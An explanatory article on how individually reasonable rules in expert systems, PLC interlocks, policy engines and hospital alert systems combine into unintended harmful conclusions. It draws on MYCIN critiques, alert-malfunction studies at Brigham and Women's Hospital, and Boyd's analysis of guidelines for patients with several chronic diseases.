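# Unintended harmful inferences in expert systems and rule-based safety logic

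## What rules, interlocks and policies are, and how a harmful inference arises

A rule-based system is a computer program whose behaviour is written as explicit if-then rules, each specifying what to conclude or do when certain conditions hold. Researchers in the 1970s built such programs to advise physicians on infections. Factories use them to run valves and pumps, and computer networks use them to control who may open which file. A single rule is usually short enough for its author to check by eye, but the rules operate as a set, called the rule base, which can produce a result that appears in no individual rule. An unintended harmful inference is a dangerous conclusion or action that follows from the rules together, though no author intended it and each rule looks reasonable alone.

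The main types of rule-based system in which harmful inferences matter are expert systems, plant controllers and policy engines. They evaluate their rules differently, which affects how rules interfere with one another and how much time people have to notice a problem.

### Expert systems

Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982), in *The Organization of Expert Systems*, describe expert systems as programs for problems hard enough to call for an expert's knowledge. Much of that knowledge takes the form of production rules, IF-THEN statements that add a conclusion or trigger an action when their conditions hold. One example comes from MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics. If the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then the organism is bacteroides, with a strength of 0.7. (MYCIN attached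 such a number, a certainty factor between -1 and 1, to each conclusion.)

Besides the rules, the program has a working memory, which holds the facts established so far, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to those facts. The engine repeats a cycle of three steps, which UT Austin's *Production System (OPS-5)* calls match, conflict resolution and act. It finds every rule whose conditions the current facts meet, selects one, carries out its THEN part, and starts again with the altered memory. It halts when no rule matches.

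This is forward chaining, which reasons from facts to whatever follows from them. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism. The engine collects the rules that conclude something about the goal and checks their conditions. If a condition depends on a fact not yet in memory, the engine makes that fact a new goal and repeats the process.

Several rules often match at once, so the engine needs a way to choose among them. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a 1977 survey by Davis and King, lists five: following a fixed order of rules, ranking the facts they match, preferring the most specific rule, using a network of precedence between rules, and preferring whatever the engine used or updated most recently. The lecture notes *Conflict resolution* add refractoriness, which stops a rule from firing twice on the same data. MYCIN generally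 avoided the choice by running all the relevant rules, because its designers wanted a medical system to take every piece of evidence into account.

Davis and King mention simulations of human memory that differ only in the order of two rules and yet behave very differently. In an ordered rule base, a rule low on the list has an unwritten condition that no rule above it matched first. Order stops mattering, according to Stefik and colleagues, when the facts and rules are reliable and the program only ever adds conclusions, but few real tasks meet these conditions.

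Rules in a pure production system interact through a shared memory instead of calling one another. Each rule writes facts there, and any other rule can read them. This makes it easy to add a rule without changing the others, but it is also why the system's overall behaviour, as Davis and King put it, "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules".

### Plant controllers, interlocks and trips

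Industrial plants mostly run on programmable logic controllers, or PLCs. According to Margetts's *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*, PLCs began as replacements for the electrical relays that switched power to industrial processes. A common way to program one is the ladder diagram, in which each "rung" is a small rule such as "if this combination of contacts is closed, energise that output."

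A PLC runs in repeated scans. In each scan, it reads all its sensors, runs its program once from the first rung to the last, and writes the results to motors and valves. Scans typically repeat every 1 to 100 milliseconds, according to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying ladder programs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains that sensor readings stay constant while the program runs, so if a door closes halfway through a scan, the program treats it as open until the next scan. Internal variables, however, can change during a scan, and later statements use the new values. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of PLC programs written by language models, points out that the order of assignments can therefore change the result.

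Some of this logic exists only for safety. Guidance from HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip detects that the plant has passed a safe limit and acts to restore a safe state. It should normally stay tripped until someone resets it. An interlock blocks a command that might start a hazard, from either an operator or the control system, and releases by itself once the condition clears. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* uses "interlock" more broadly, for both a switch that stops a machine from running and a protective response when a process goes out of limits. In this broader sense, which is more useful, an interlock is logic that forbids or forces an action unless stated conditions hold.

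Engineers often write interlocks as a table of causes and effects, which is a compact form of Boolean algebra. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, give an example with four inputs:

Out₁ = (In₁ ∧ In₂) ∨ (¬In₃ ∧ ¬In₄)

The output switches on if inputs 1 and 2 are both on, or if inputs 3 and 4 are both off.

The safe state is the condition that designers choose for a system to move to, or stay in, when it detects a fault. For many machines that state is "off", and they are usually designed so that losing power has the same result. For example, a spring closes the valve when the electricity or compressed air fails. But HSE also describes plants where equipment must keep working to maintain safety, for example by providing emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. The right response can also change during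 a single batch. In the reactor that Margetts analyses, the response to a fault during filling is to abandon the sequence and set the valves to their safe positions, but the response to a dangerous fault during the reaction is to dump the contents into a tank of cold water. A rule that sends the plant to "the safe state" therefore has to identify the stage correctly first.

A PLC's output goes straight to the equipment, whereas expert systems in process plants normally only support operators, according to HSE. An operator has at least some chance of rejecting bad advice.

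### Policy engines

A policy engine is software that decides whether to allow a request by checking permit and deny rules against the request's attributes, which describe who is asking, what they want to access, what they want to do with it, and the circumstances. Suppose one hospital rule permits doctors to read the records of patients on their ward, and another denies staff access to their relatives' records. Both seem right, but when a doctor's father is admitted to the doctor's ward, both rules apply and give incompatible results, which is called a rule conflict.

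The engine has to return one answer, so a policy needs a method for combining the results of its rules, such as letting any denial override the other results. In OASIS's *xacml v4.0 csd01*, a 2024 draft of a standard language for such policies, the basis for a decision is supposed to be a policy, which contains rules and a procedure for combining them, rather than a single rule. Evaluation can also end in "not applicable" or "indeterminate", and someone has to decide what happens to the request in those cases.

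### Three sensible rules

In an invented example, a company stores archives in a room that it can flood with carbon dioxide to put out a fire. The gas also suffocates people. Staff working inside hold the fire doors open on magnetic catches and shut them when they leave. Three people have each contributed a rule.

- Rule 1, from the fire engineer: IF there is smoke in the store, THEN record "fire in store" and release the door catches.
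- Rule 2, from the building manager, who wanted the lights to go off at night: IF the doors are shut, THEN record "store is empty".
- Rule 3, from the firm that installed the gas: IF "fire in store" AND "store is empty", THEN open the gas valve.

Rule 3 contains a precaution. If smoke appears while an archivist is at the back of the room and the doors are on their catches, a forward-chaining engine proceeds as follows.

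| Cycle | Facts in memory | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smoke; doors open | Rule 1 | adds "fire in store"; the doors swing shut and the sensors report it |
| 2 | smoke; fire in store; doors shut | Rule 2 | adds "store is empty" |
| 3 | smoke; fire in store; doors shut; store is empty | Rule 3 | opens the gas valve on the archivist |

The harmful inference arises because Rule 2 relies on a proxy signal, a measurable quantity that stands in for the fact that matters. Shut doors were decent evidence of an empty room as long as only departing staff shut them. Rule 1 shuts them for another reason, so they stop indicating an empty room just when Rule 3 depends on that evidence. Every sensor reading is true, and no two rules contradict each other. Choosing differently between rules would not have helped either, because refractoriness keeps Rule 1 from firing again on the same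 smoke, which leaves only one candidate in each cycle.

On a PLC the same rules would be three rungs. In the first scan after the doors register as shut, the second rung sets "store is empty" and the third reads that new value and opens the valve. Swapping those two rungs would delay the gas by one scan, perhaps a tenth of a second.

Under backward chaining, the outcome depends on the order of Rule 3's two conditions, although most readers would take both versions to mean the same thing. The engine starts by asking whether to release the gas. If it checks the conditions in the order written, establishing "fire in store" fires Rule 1, which shuts the doors, so the test for an empty store then succeeds and the engine releases the gas. If the conditions are reversed, the engine finds the doors open, abandons Rule 3 and leaves the archivist unharmed.

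### Neighbouring kinds of failure

Each rule in the archive does what its author meant, so the problem there differs from a mistyped rule. If the gas firm had written "store is not empty" by accident, anyone could have found the error by comparing that one rule with its author's intention.

HSE distinguishes random hardware faults, which engineers can guard against by installing duplicate parts, from systematic failures, which come from the design. An unintended harmful inference is a systematic failure and happens with no hardware broken. The same situation produces the same result every time, so a second controller running the same rules would take the same harmful action. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson says that software normally causes harm this way, by doing exactly what its developers intended when that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. She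 traces most such losses to requirements that make wrong assumptions about the plant or leave some situations out.

Deliberate misuse differs from an unintended harmful inference because someone wants the outcome. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) deals with a clear case, malicious logic hidden in a controller's program.

These boundaries are less clear in real accidents. A worn catch could let the archive doors close by themselves, and this hardware fault would give a false "store is empty" to rules already set up to act on it. An intruder who knew the rules could light a match to trigger them. Leveson holds that several causes usually contribute to a loss. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "interactive complexity" to describe systems whose parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, and he was thinking mainly of combinations of failures.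 Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that parts that are working correctly can also interact unsafely.

"Looks reasonable alone" is also a matter of judgement. A strict reviewer might call Rule 2 wrong, because shut doors don't prove that a room is empty. The building manager could fairly reply that the rule was good enough for the lights. Whether a rule is reasonable depends on how other people later use its conclusion, which its author may have no way of knowing.

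### Satisfiability, properties and counterexamples

Testing can find some of these interactions, but the number of cases quickly becomes too large to cover. Twenty on-off inputs have just over a million combinations, even without counting values the program stores from earlier scans. Margetts thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to test every combination at every step. The alternative is to treat the rules as logic and search for harmful interactions by calculation.

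A set of conditions is satisfiable if at least one situation makes all of them true together. "The tank is above 80 degrees" and "the valve is shut" are satisfiable, but "the tank is above 80 degrees" and "the tank is below 60 degrees" are not, so a rule that required both could never fire. Programs called SMT solvers check satisfiability for formulas over numbers, strings and other data. In the archive, the conditions are satisfiable because there can be smoke, shut doors and a person inside at the same time.

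That alone doesn't prove danger, because a combination may be logically possible and still never come about. So the analyst also describes how the system moves from one state to the next. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), on verifying controllers built from open hardware, does this for a PLC with a set of states S, a starting state s₀ and a relation R that links each state to those that can follow it after one scan. A safety property φ is then a statement that must hold after every scan:

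φ(s) holds for every state s that the system can reach from s₀ through R.

For the archive, the property φ is "the gas valve is not open while a person is inside". A counterexample is a situation or sequence of steps that violates φ. Here it starts with a person inside, the doors open and smoke in the room, then goes through the three firings in the table. An engineer can replay it to see which assumption failed.

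However, the search is useful only if the analyst checks the right property. Suppose the analyst had written instead that the valve never opens unless memory contains "store is empty". Rule 3 guarantees this, so a verification tool would correctly prove it, but the archivist would still be exposed to the gas. The useful property mentions a person inside the room. None of the three rules includes that fact, so the analyst has to add it to the model from knowledge of how people use the store.

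## How medical expert systems reached unsafe conclusions

Critics who worked with the rules of MYCIN, a well-known expert system for choosing antibiotics, found that it could count the same evidence several times and that some rules written as definite did not always hold. Hospitals now run thousands of simpler rules in their record systems, where related failures have gone unnoticed for years.

### Counting one fact three times

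A certainty factor of 0.4 for *E. coli* doesn't mean a 40% chance that the patient has *E. coli*. The number measures how far a piece of evidence should move the physician's belief, upwards if it is positive and downwards if it is negative. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them into

x + y(1 − x)

The first rule leaves a gap of 1 − x between the current value and certainty, and the second closes a fraction y of that gap. The result is the same in either order and never exceeds 1.

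Suppose three invented rules each give a certainty of 0.4 to the conclusion that a patient has a blood infection. The first applies when the patient reports a fever, the second when the temperature chart shows a high reading, and the third when the patient has a prescription to bring down a fever. The first two findings give 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the third raises this to 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.784. But all three findings reflect the same fever. A physician who already knows about the fever learns nothing more about infection from the prescription, so the total should have stayed at 0.4.

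David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, analysed the assumption behind this arithmetic in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1986). Their analysis uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence that favours the hypothesis, Heckerman and Horvitz give a conversion that fits MYCIN's method:

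CF = (λ − 1)/λ, so 1 − CF = 1/λ

If two findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, their likelihood ratios multiply. If their certainty factors (CFs) are x and y, then 1 − CF for the pair is (1 − x)(1 − y), which rearranges to MYCIN's formula, CF = x + y − xy. So the formula is correct when findings are independent in this way, but it treats all findings as if they were.

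A factor of 0.4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.67, and a factor of 0.784 to a ratio of 4.63. If 10% of patients like this one have a blood infection, the fever alone should raise the probability to about 16%. Counting the fever three times raises it to about 34%.

Whether the inflated figure hurts anyone depends on how the program uses it. It could lead to an unnecessary drug, or it could lead the program to withhold a necessary one, for example if another rule stopped the search for other causes once one explanation passed 0.7. Each of the four rules would look sensible to its author, and the error would come from adding their results together.

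Some of MYCIN's real rules overlap in this way. William Clancey, who tried to turn the program into a tutor for medical students, prints several of them in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. One rule gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4 if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids. Another gives it 0.75 if the patient's white blood cell count is very low. Clancey traces both rules to the same idea, that the patient's immune system is suppressed and bacteria already living in the body can therefore cause an infection. The formula combines the two values into 0.85. The second sign should add less than the formula allows, because the first has already told the physician that the patient's defences are down.

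According to Clancey, though, the factors in such rules reflected both how probable a diagnosis was and how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. An author worried about missing *E. coli* might have wanted a number as high as 0.85, even if it overstated the probability.

### Two meanings of modularity

Production rules were attractive because an author could add one without rewriting the rest. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that people had confused two properties. Syntactic modularity means that an author can add or remove a rule without editing the others, and the program will still run. Semantic modularity means that the other rules also remain valid after the change. Production systems are syntactically modular by design, which made it easy to assume that they were semantically modular too.

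For certainty factors they define semantic modularity as

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and e is the information the program already has. The equation requires E to have the same strength whether the program already has a great deal of information or none (∅). MYCIN stored one number per rule, with no place to record e, so its rules relied on the equation holding in every case.

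The equation fails even in a small example. Suppose you hold one of three urns, each equally likely. Urn 1 contains one white ball and one black, urn 2 only white balls, and urn 3 only black ones. You draw a ball, put it back, and draw again. If the first ball is black, your belief that you hold urn 1 stays at one third, because the draw rules out urn 2 but favours urn 3. If the first ball is white and the second is black, you know you hold urn 1. The rule "IF black THEN urn 1" must therefore have a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

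This problem arises because there are more than two possible answers. "Not urn 1" is a mixture of urns 2 and 3, and each draw changes the mixture. Heckerman and Horvitz cite earlier work showing that the independence assumption is incompatible with repeated updating whenever there are three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover all the possibilities. A program that identifies bacteria must consider many more than three hypotheses.

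Evidence that points to several causes creates another difficulty. In their 1987 paper *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz discuss a man whose neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The call strongly suggests a burglary, and they give it a factor of 0.8. But if the radio has just reported an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm, they give the same call only 0.1. Developers could write a separate rule for every combination of clues, but the number of rules would then grow exponentially.

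They instead recommend belief networks, which record how the probability of each finding depends on its causes. Someone who adds a new cause has to revise only the probabilities of the findings it directly affects.

MYCIN's creators didn't really dispute this criticism. Heckerman and Horvitz note that two of them, Buchanan and Shortliffe, had already written that many of the program's rules lacked this kind of independence. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, another paper from the same Stanford laboratory, finds the same independence assumption in INTERNIST-1, another influential medical program.

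This argument from probability theory doesn't measure how often MYCIN gave bad advice. The computer scientist John McCarthy reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. A program can evidently perform well despite combining numbers badly if the right answer still usually ranks first. That is less reassuring in unusual cases where several overlapping findings favour the wrong answer.

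### Definite rules depend on one another too

Heckerman and Horvitz (1987) exempt rules that hold with certainty, on the condition that definite beliefs are monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns them. For example, if lines A and B are parallel, they don't intersect, and no rule added later can make this false. But many definite rules in expert systems don't meet this condition.

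MYCIN itself provides an example. Clancey prints part of a consultation to show how the program explained its questions, and it involves these rules, slightly simplified:

- Rule 343: IF the patient is not a compromised host, THEN the patient is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed.
- Rule 395: IF the patient is not immunosuppressed, THEN the patient has definitely (1.0) not received corticosteroids.
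- Rule 543: IF bacterial meningitis needs treatment, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, THEN the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

In one consultation, MYCIN is evaluating Rule 543, which depends on whether the patient has taken steroids. It chains backwards and asks the physician whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The physician types "no". From that answer, the program concludes with full certainty that the patient has not taken steroids, and it drops Rule 543 without ever asking about steroids.

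Clancey doesn't present this as an error, and for that patient the conclusion may have been true. But a physician treating a patient with a recent course of steroids might think "compromised host" means something like leukaemia or an organ transplant, and also answer "no". MYCIN would then record as definite a false statement about the patient's medication that nobody had made. It would also lose a reason to choose drugs that work against *E. coli*, unless another rule supplied one. Each rule reads like common sense, since steroids suppress the immune system and a patient with normal immunity presumably isn't on them. But by writing 1.0, the author treated that presumption as certain.

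Rule 395 has an incomplete premise, as did the archive's rule about shut doors. The shut-door rule also had no certainty factor, even though its validity depended on the rest of the rule base.

Rules that trigger actions raise a different problem, because an action isn't true or false. One of MYCIN's rules prohibits prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey points out that a physician who knows the reason also knows to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. If other rules exclude every alternative, one because of an allergy and another because of failing kidneys, the child goes untreated even though each prohibition is correct on its own. Whether to apply the tetracycline rule therefore depends on which drugs the other rules still allow.

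MYCIN also contained rules whose conditions referred to the results of other rules. Rule 86 suggested slow-growing types of organism if the culture was more than two days old and the program had not yet determined whether the organism needed oxygen. MYCIN ran such rules only after all the ordinary ones. Someone who added an ordinary rule about oxygen for an unrelated purpose could therefore prevent Rule 86 from applying without editing it.

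Heckerman and Horvitz's exemption covers statements without exceptions, in a program that only accumulates facts. Leaving out certainty factors, as engineers do in interlocks and access policies, doesn't make rules independent of one another.

### What clause order contained

The order of a rule's conditions often mattered in MYCIN, which used backward chaining. Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a teaching program. He had expected to pass the experts' knowledge on to students by showing them the rules, but much of that knowledge was in the order of the conditions, which the program couldn't explain.

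The rule about alcoholism lists its conditions in this order: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN worked through conditions from first to last, so it established that there was meningitis before it considered which kind. A physician would also proceed from the general to the particular, but no rule stated this strategy. The age clause stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks, by assuming that no one under 18 is an alcoholic. Clancey remarks that a relation like this isn't a matter of definition and should have carried a certainty factor.

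The order of MYCIN's rules had no medical meaning. The program tried them by number, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. A reader therefore could not tell which sequences expressed medical judgement and which were accidental.

Most reorderings would have produced nothing worse than odd questions, since MYCIN ran all the relevant rules anyway. The more serious risk was that a later editor without access to the original authors could have deleted a clause that looked redundant and changed the program's plan. When Clancey's group rebuilt the rule base as a new system called NEOMYCIN, they spent many hours with those authors working out what the clauses were for.

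The meanings of parameters also drifted. MYCIN had a parameter for whether an organism was "significant", and over time rule authors used it both for evidence of an infection and for the judgement that a culture was free of contamination. Clancey calls this concept broadening, and observes that it did not harm the program's performance as long as each author got the desired effect. But it makes adding rules risky, because a new rule's author may rely on one meaning while an older rule uses the other.

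Clancey's remedy was to write down the strategy and the reasons separately from the rules. He later expected less of this approach. In a 1993 note on the same work, he describes such explanations as rationales constructed after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

### Cholera and missing knowledge

In the most famous criticism of MYCIN's safety, McCarthy wrote that if a user told the program a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it would "cheerfully recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else." The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended.

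McCarthy added, however, that the physician would presumably know the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. The advice was dangerous only if someone took it as complete.

The cholera example is also a poor illustration of rules interacting, because the omission came from missing knowledge and not from any combination of MYCIN's rules. The program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but it had no concept of illness or death, so it could not represent that a patient might die before a treatment worked. It also lacked the information that cholera was outside its competence. An engineer could have checked every pair of rules for conflicts and found nothing wrong.

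The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought doctors could safely use MYCIN if someone kept it up to date, for example by adding the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers identified after the program was finished. Others thought it was nowhere near ready for use outside experiments, because it didn't know its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots.

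### Soundness and safety

By 1993 John Fox, who worked on medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, was arguing that developers had to establish separately that an expert system was sound and that it was safe. A system is sound if its conclusions follow from its knowledge, and safe if acting on its advice doesn't expose the patient to avoidable harm. Good software engineering can make a system sound and still leave it unsafe. Fox and Richard Thomson wrote in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003) that a system built to high standards and working as its designers intended can still give bad advice, for instance when a patient has an unusual combination of conditions.

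The cholera advice was arguably sound, since tetracycline does kill the bacterium, but it was unsafe. The steroid inference was also sound, in the narrow sense that it followed from the rules and the answer given.

Fox proposed giving the program explicit safety rules, separate from its medical rules. A medical rule names a disease and a drug, while a safety rule is general, such as "if a planned treatment would make a known hazard worse, look for another treatment or warn the physician". A safety rule can therefore catch a bad combination that none of the people who wrote the medical rules thought of. The idea drew on cancer medicine, where the treatments are toxic. *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* reports a review of the written plans for cancer trials, which Peter Hammond's group carried out before building a program called OaSiS.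 The plans already contained a great deal of this kind of reasoning. The group drew general safety principles from it and put them into the program, as Hammond, Sergot and Wyatt (1996) describe in *Safety reasoning in medical decision support*.

Fox and Thomson call one version of this a "guardian" function. It monitors how people use the system, flags anything unusual, and intervenes if a decision looks inappropriate or if nobody has acted on a hazard. They also recommend that developers begin with a HAZOP study, a systematic search for ways in which using a system could cause harm, and then match the effort to the risk. Their highest risk level covers systems that might recommend a drug the patient mustn't have. The next covers systems that might overlook a condition needing separate treatment, which is close to what happened with cholera. For the medical content, they suggest expert review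 and automatic checks for contradictions and gaps.

A safety rule works only if the program has the relevant facts. If the program lacks the fact that cholera kills by dehydration, a general rule to deal with urgent threats first won't lead it to prioritize rehydration. Safety rules can also interact with the other rules in the rule base. But they let the program reason about harm, which MYCIN could not do.

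In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*John Fox on AI safety*), Fox said that his group's systems had succeeded clinically but that commercial products had not adopted active safety management. He said he had naively assumed that software companies would accept a duty to show that their products were safe, as drug companies must.

The lack of urgency may be partly because there were so few known injuries. No patient was harmed in any of the MYCIN examples above. According to McCarthy, MYCIN never went into production use, the cholera case was a demonstration, and the mistaken answer about steroids is hypothetical. In *Safe expert systems* (1990), Fox described growing public concern about catastrophic errors, including a British television programme and calls for restrictions, but named no actual catastrophe. In 2003 he and Thomson found no case law on who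 is liable when such a system gives bad advice. This is weak evidence that the early systems were safe, because hardly any patient's treatment depended on MYCIN.

### Hospital alerts that stopped or multiplied

Rules did reach everyday medicine in a simpler form. Electronic record systems contain hundreds of alerts that remind clinicians to order tests or warn them about drugs. Most are single IF-THEN statements without chaining or certainty factors, so they should be much easier to get right.

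In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues investigated decision support failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They found the first by accident, when an alert didn't appear while Wright was demonstrating the system to other researchers. The team then plotted how often each of the 201 active alerts had fired over several years and looked for odd patterns. For four malfunctions, they fitted a statistical model to the periods when the alerts worked normally, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends, and estimated how many alerts were missing or superfluous.

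| Alert | What had changed | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The system's internal code for the drug went from 40 to 7099 | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking, with no values to match | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade tidied up some variables | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
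| Antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

One rule alerted clinicians to check the thyroid of anyone who had taken amiodarone, coded as drug 40, for a year. Another team later changed the drug's code, but the rule still used the old one. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule missed new patients, who got the new code, but none of them was due for a test until a year had passed. The number of alerts therefore fell so gradually that nobody noticed.

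The antiplatelet rule suggested a drug such as aspirin if a patient had coronary artery disease, was taking no antiplatelet drug, and had no reason to avoid one. It checked the patient's medications by querying the classification service for a list of antiplatelet drugs. After the restart, the service returned none. The rule therefore treated every heart patient as untreated and recommended antiplatelet drugs to people who were already taking them. It relied on an empty list as a sign that the patient was taking no such drug, which was no longer reliable once the service failed.

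These two alerts fit the pattern of an unintended harmful inference fairly well, since in each case a rule that was correct when written gave bad results because of something outside it. The lead alert is closer to a typing mistake. Its rule included a condition with no permitted value, which is always false, so the rule could never fire. The team suspected that an engineer had opened the wrong rule. The upgrade problem was an ordinary programming bug, which produced reminders for a healthy two-month-old boy to have a mammogram and a Pap smear.

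Clinicians complained about the extra alerts almost immediately, but the two alerts that had stopped appearing stayed broken for more than a year. The hand-kept log showed no change to the lead rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find the rule's earlier version.

Wright and colleagues surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospital software, to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached a clinician. Officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply,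 so these figures can't show how common malfunctions are across all hospitals.

Later work makes it less likely that Boston was unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collected nine cases involving how a patient takes a drug, some with false alerts and others with missing ones. A common cause was that a rule's list of routes included ones by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body, so the rule could treat a skin cream like a tablet.

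None of these totals counts injured patients. One patient can trigger the same alert many times in a single visit, and a clinician may order the test without a reminder. *Where Does Responsibility Lie*, a 2022 legal analysis, reports that serious lapses attributed to decision support have harmed some patients, and it lists both system errors and confusing screen design as causes. Nobody can work out from the alert counts how much of that harm came from rules like these.

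Developers still rely on the safeguard that McCarthy described, a physician who knows better than the program. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System*, a recent study, describes a program for managing the blood thinner warfarin that lets the clinician disregard any recommendation. This protects patients from advice that looks wrong, but it does much less when a needed alert never appears, because the clinician has no advice to evaluate.

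### Five guidelines for one patient

Wright's alerts failed because something had changed or broken, but medical rules can also produce a bad plan when all of them are current and working. Cynthia Boyd and colleagues showed how in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (2005). A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a disease, usually written by a committee of specialists in it. But in 1999, 48% of people aged 65 or over on Medicare, the American public insurance programme, had at least three chronic conditions.

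The team reviewed the leading American or international guidelines for nine common chronic diseases. Two investigators independently recorded whether each guideline addressed older patients who have several illnesses. They disagreed on 22 of 117 judgements and resolved them by discussion. Seven of the nine guidelines discussed older adults or accompanying diseases, but only four discussed older people with several diseases.

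They then invented a patient, a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition), all moderately severe. They applied all five relevant guidelines to her, choosing the simplest and cheapest option wherever a guideline allowed a choice. Together, the guidelines called for 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five set times, which cost $406 a month. She also had 14 other tasks, such as exercising and checking her feet.

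Several of the treatments worked against one another:

- For high blood pressure she takes a diuretic, which can raise her blood sugar and weaken her diabetes drug, glyburide.
- For arthritis she takes naproxen, which can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic.
- For diabetes she takes aspirin, which increases the risk of bleeding when she also takes naproxen.
- For osteoporosis she takes calcium, which may make the aspirin less effective.

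These interactions don't all matter equally. Boyd and colleagues note, for example, that the diuretic's effect on blood sugar is probably small. But the arthritis treatment partly counteracts the blood pressure treatment, which partly counteracts the diabetes treatment, a result that no committee recommended.

The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline warns that some patients with advanced nerve damage in their feet should avoid it. These two rules could conflict for a woman with osteoporosis, diabetes and such nerve damage.

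Doctors routinely adjust guidelines, and a good physician would probably stop some of these drugs. Boyd and colleagues worried that payment schemes that reward doctors for following each single-disease standard would penalise that judgement. Software that turned each guideline into its own set of alerts would also discourage it, because the doctor would see five sets of reminders, each correct for one disease.

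This would be hard to fix by writing guidelines for combinations of diseases. Boyd and colleagues expected such guidelines to be unwieldy and to rest on very little evidence, and they called for trials that include older patients with several diseases. The nine diseases in their review alone allow 466 combinations of three or more.

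## Checking a rule base for conflicts, gaps and loops

Boyd's team worked out by hand how five guidelines would interfere with one another in a single patient. A program can do part of this work if the rules are written in a formal language. Since 1982 researchers have built tools that examine a rule base without running it and list its anomalies, patterns that often come from a mistake. These tools catch many slips and some dangerous interactions, but they can only compare the rules with one another and with the facts about the world they are given.

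### Types of anomaly

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines the main anomalies in terms of logic. The examples here are invented rules for a tank of heated water.

- A rule is redundant if the other rules already give its result. Given "IF the level is above 2 metres, THEN the tank is full" and "IF the tank is full, THEN shut the inlet", the rule "IF the level is above 2 metres, THEN shut the inlet" adds nothing.
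- One rule subsumes another if it reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions. "IF the tank is full, THEN shut the inlet" subsumes "IF the tank is full AND the heater is on, THEN shut the inlet".
- A rule conflict, like the one in the hospital's access policy, arises between "IF the tank is hot, THEN open the inlet" and "IF the tank is hot AND full, THEN shut the inlet".
- Rules are circular if a conclusion can depend on itself. "IF the inlet is blocked, THEN the flow is low" and "IF the flow is low, THEN the inlet is blocked" can send a backward-chaining engine round forever, unless it can ask the operator about one of them.
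- A rule is missing if some possible situation produces no result. If there are rules for a low level and a high level only, the program has no answer for a half-full tank.
- A conclusion leads nowhere if no other rule uses it and the program never reports it. This often comes from a misspelling, for example when one rule concludes "leeking" and another looks for "leaking".

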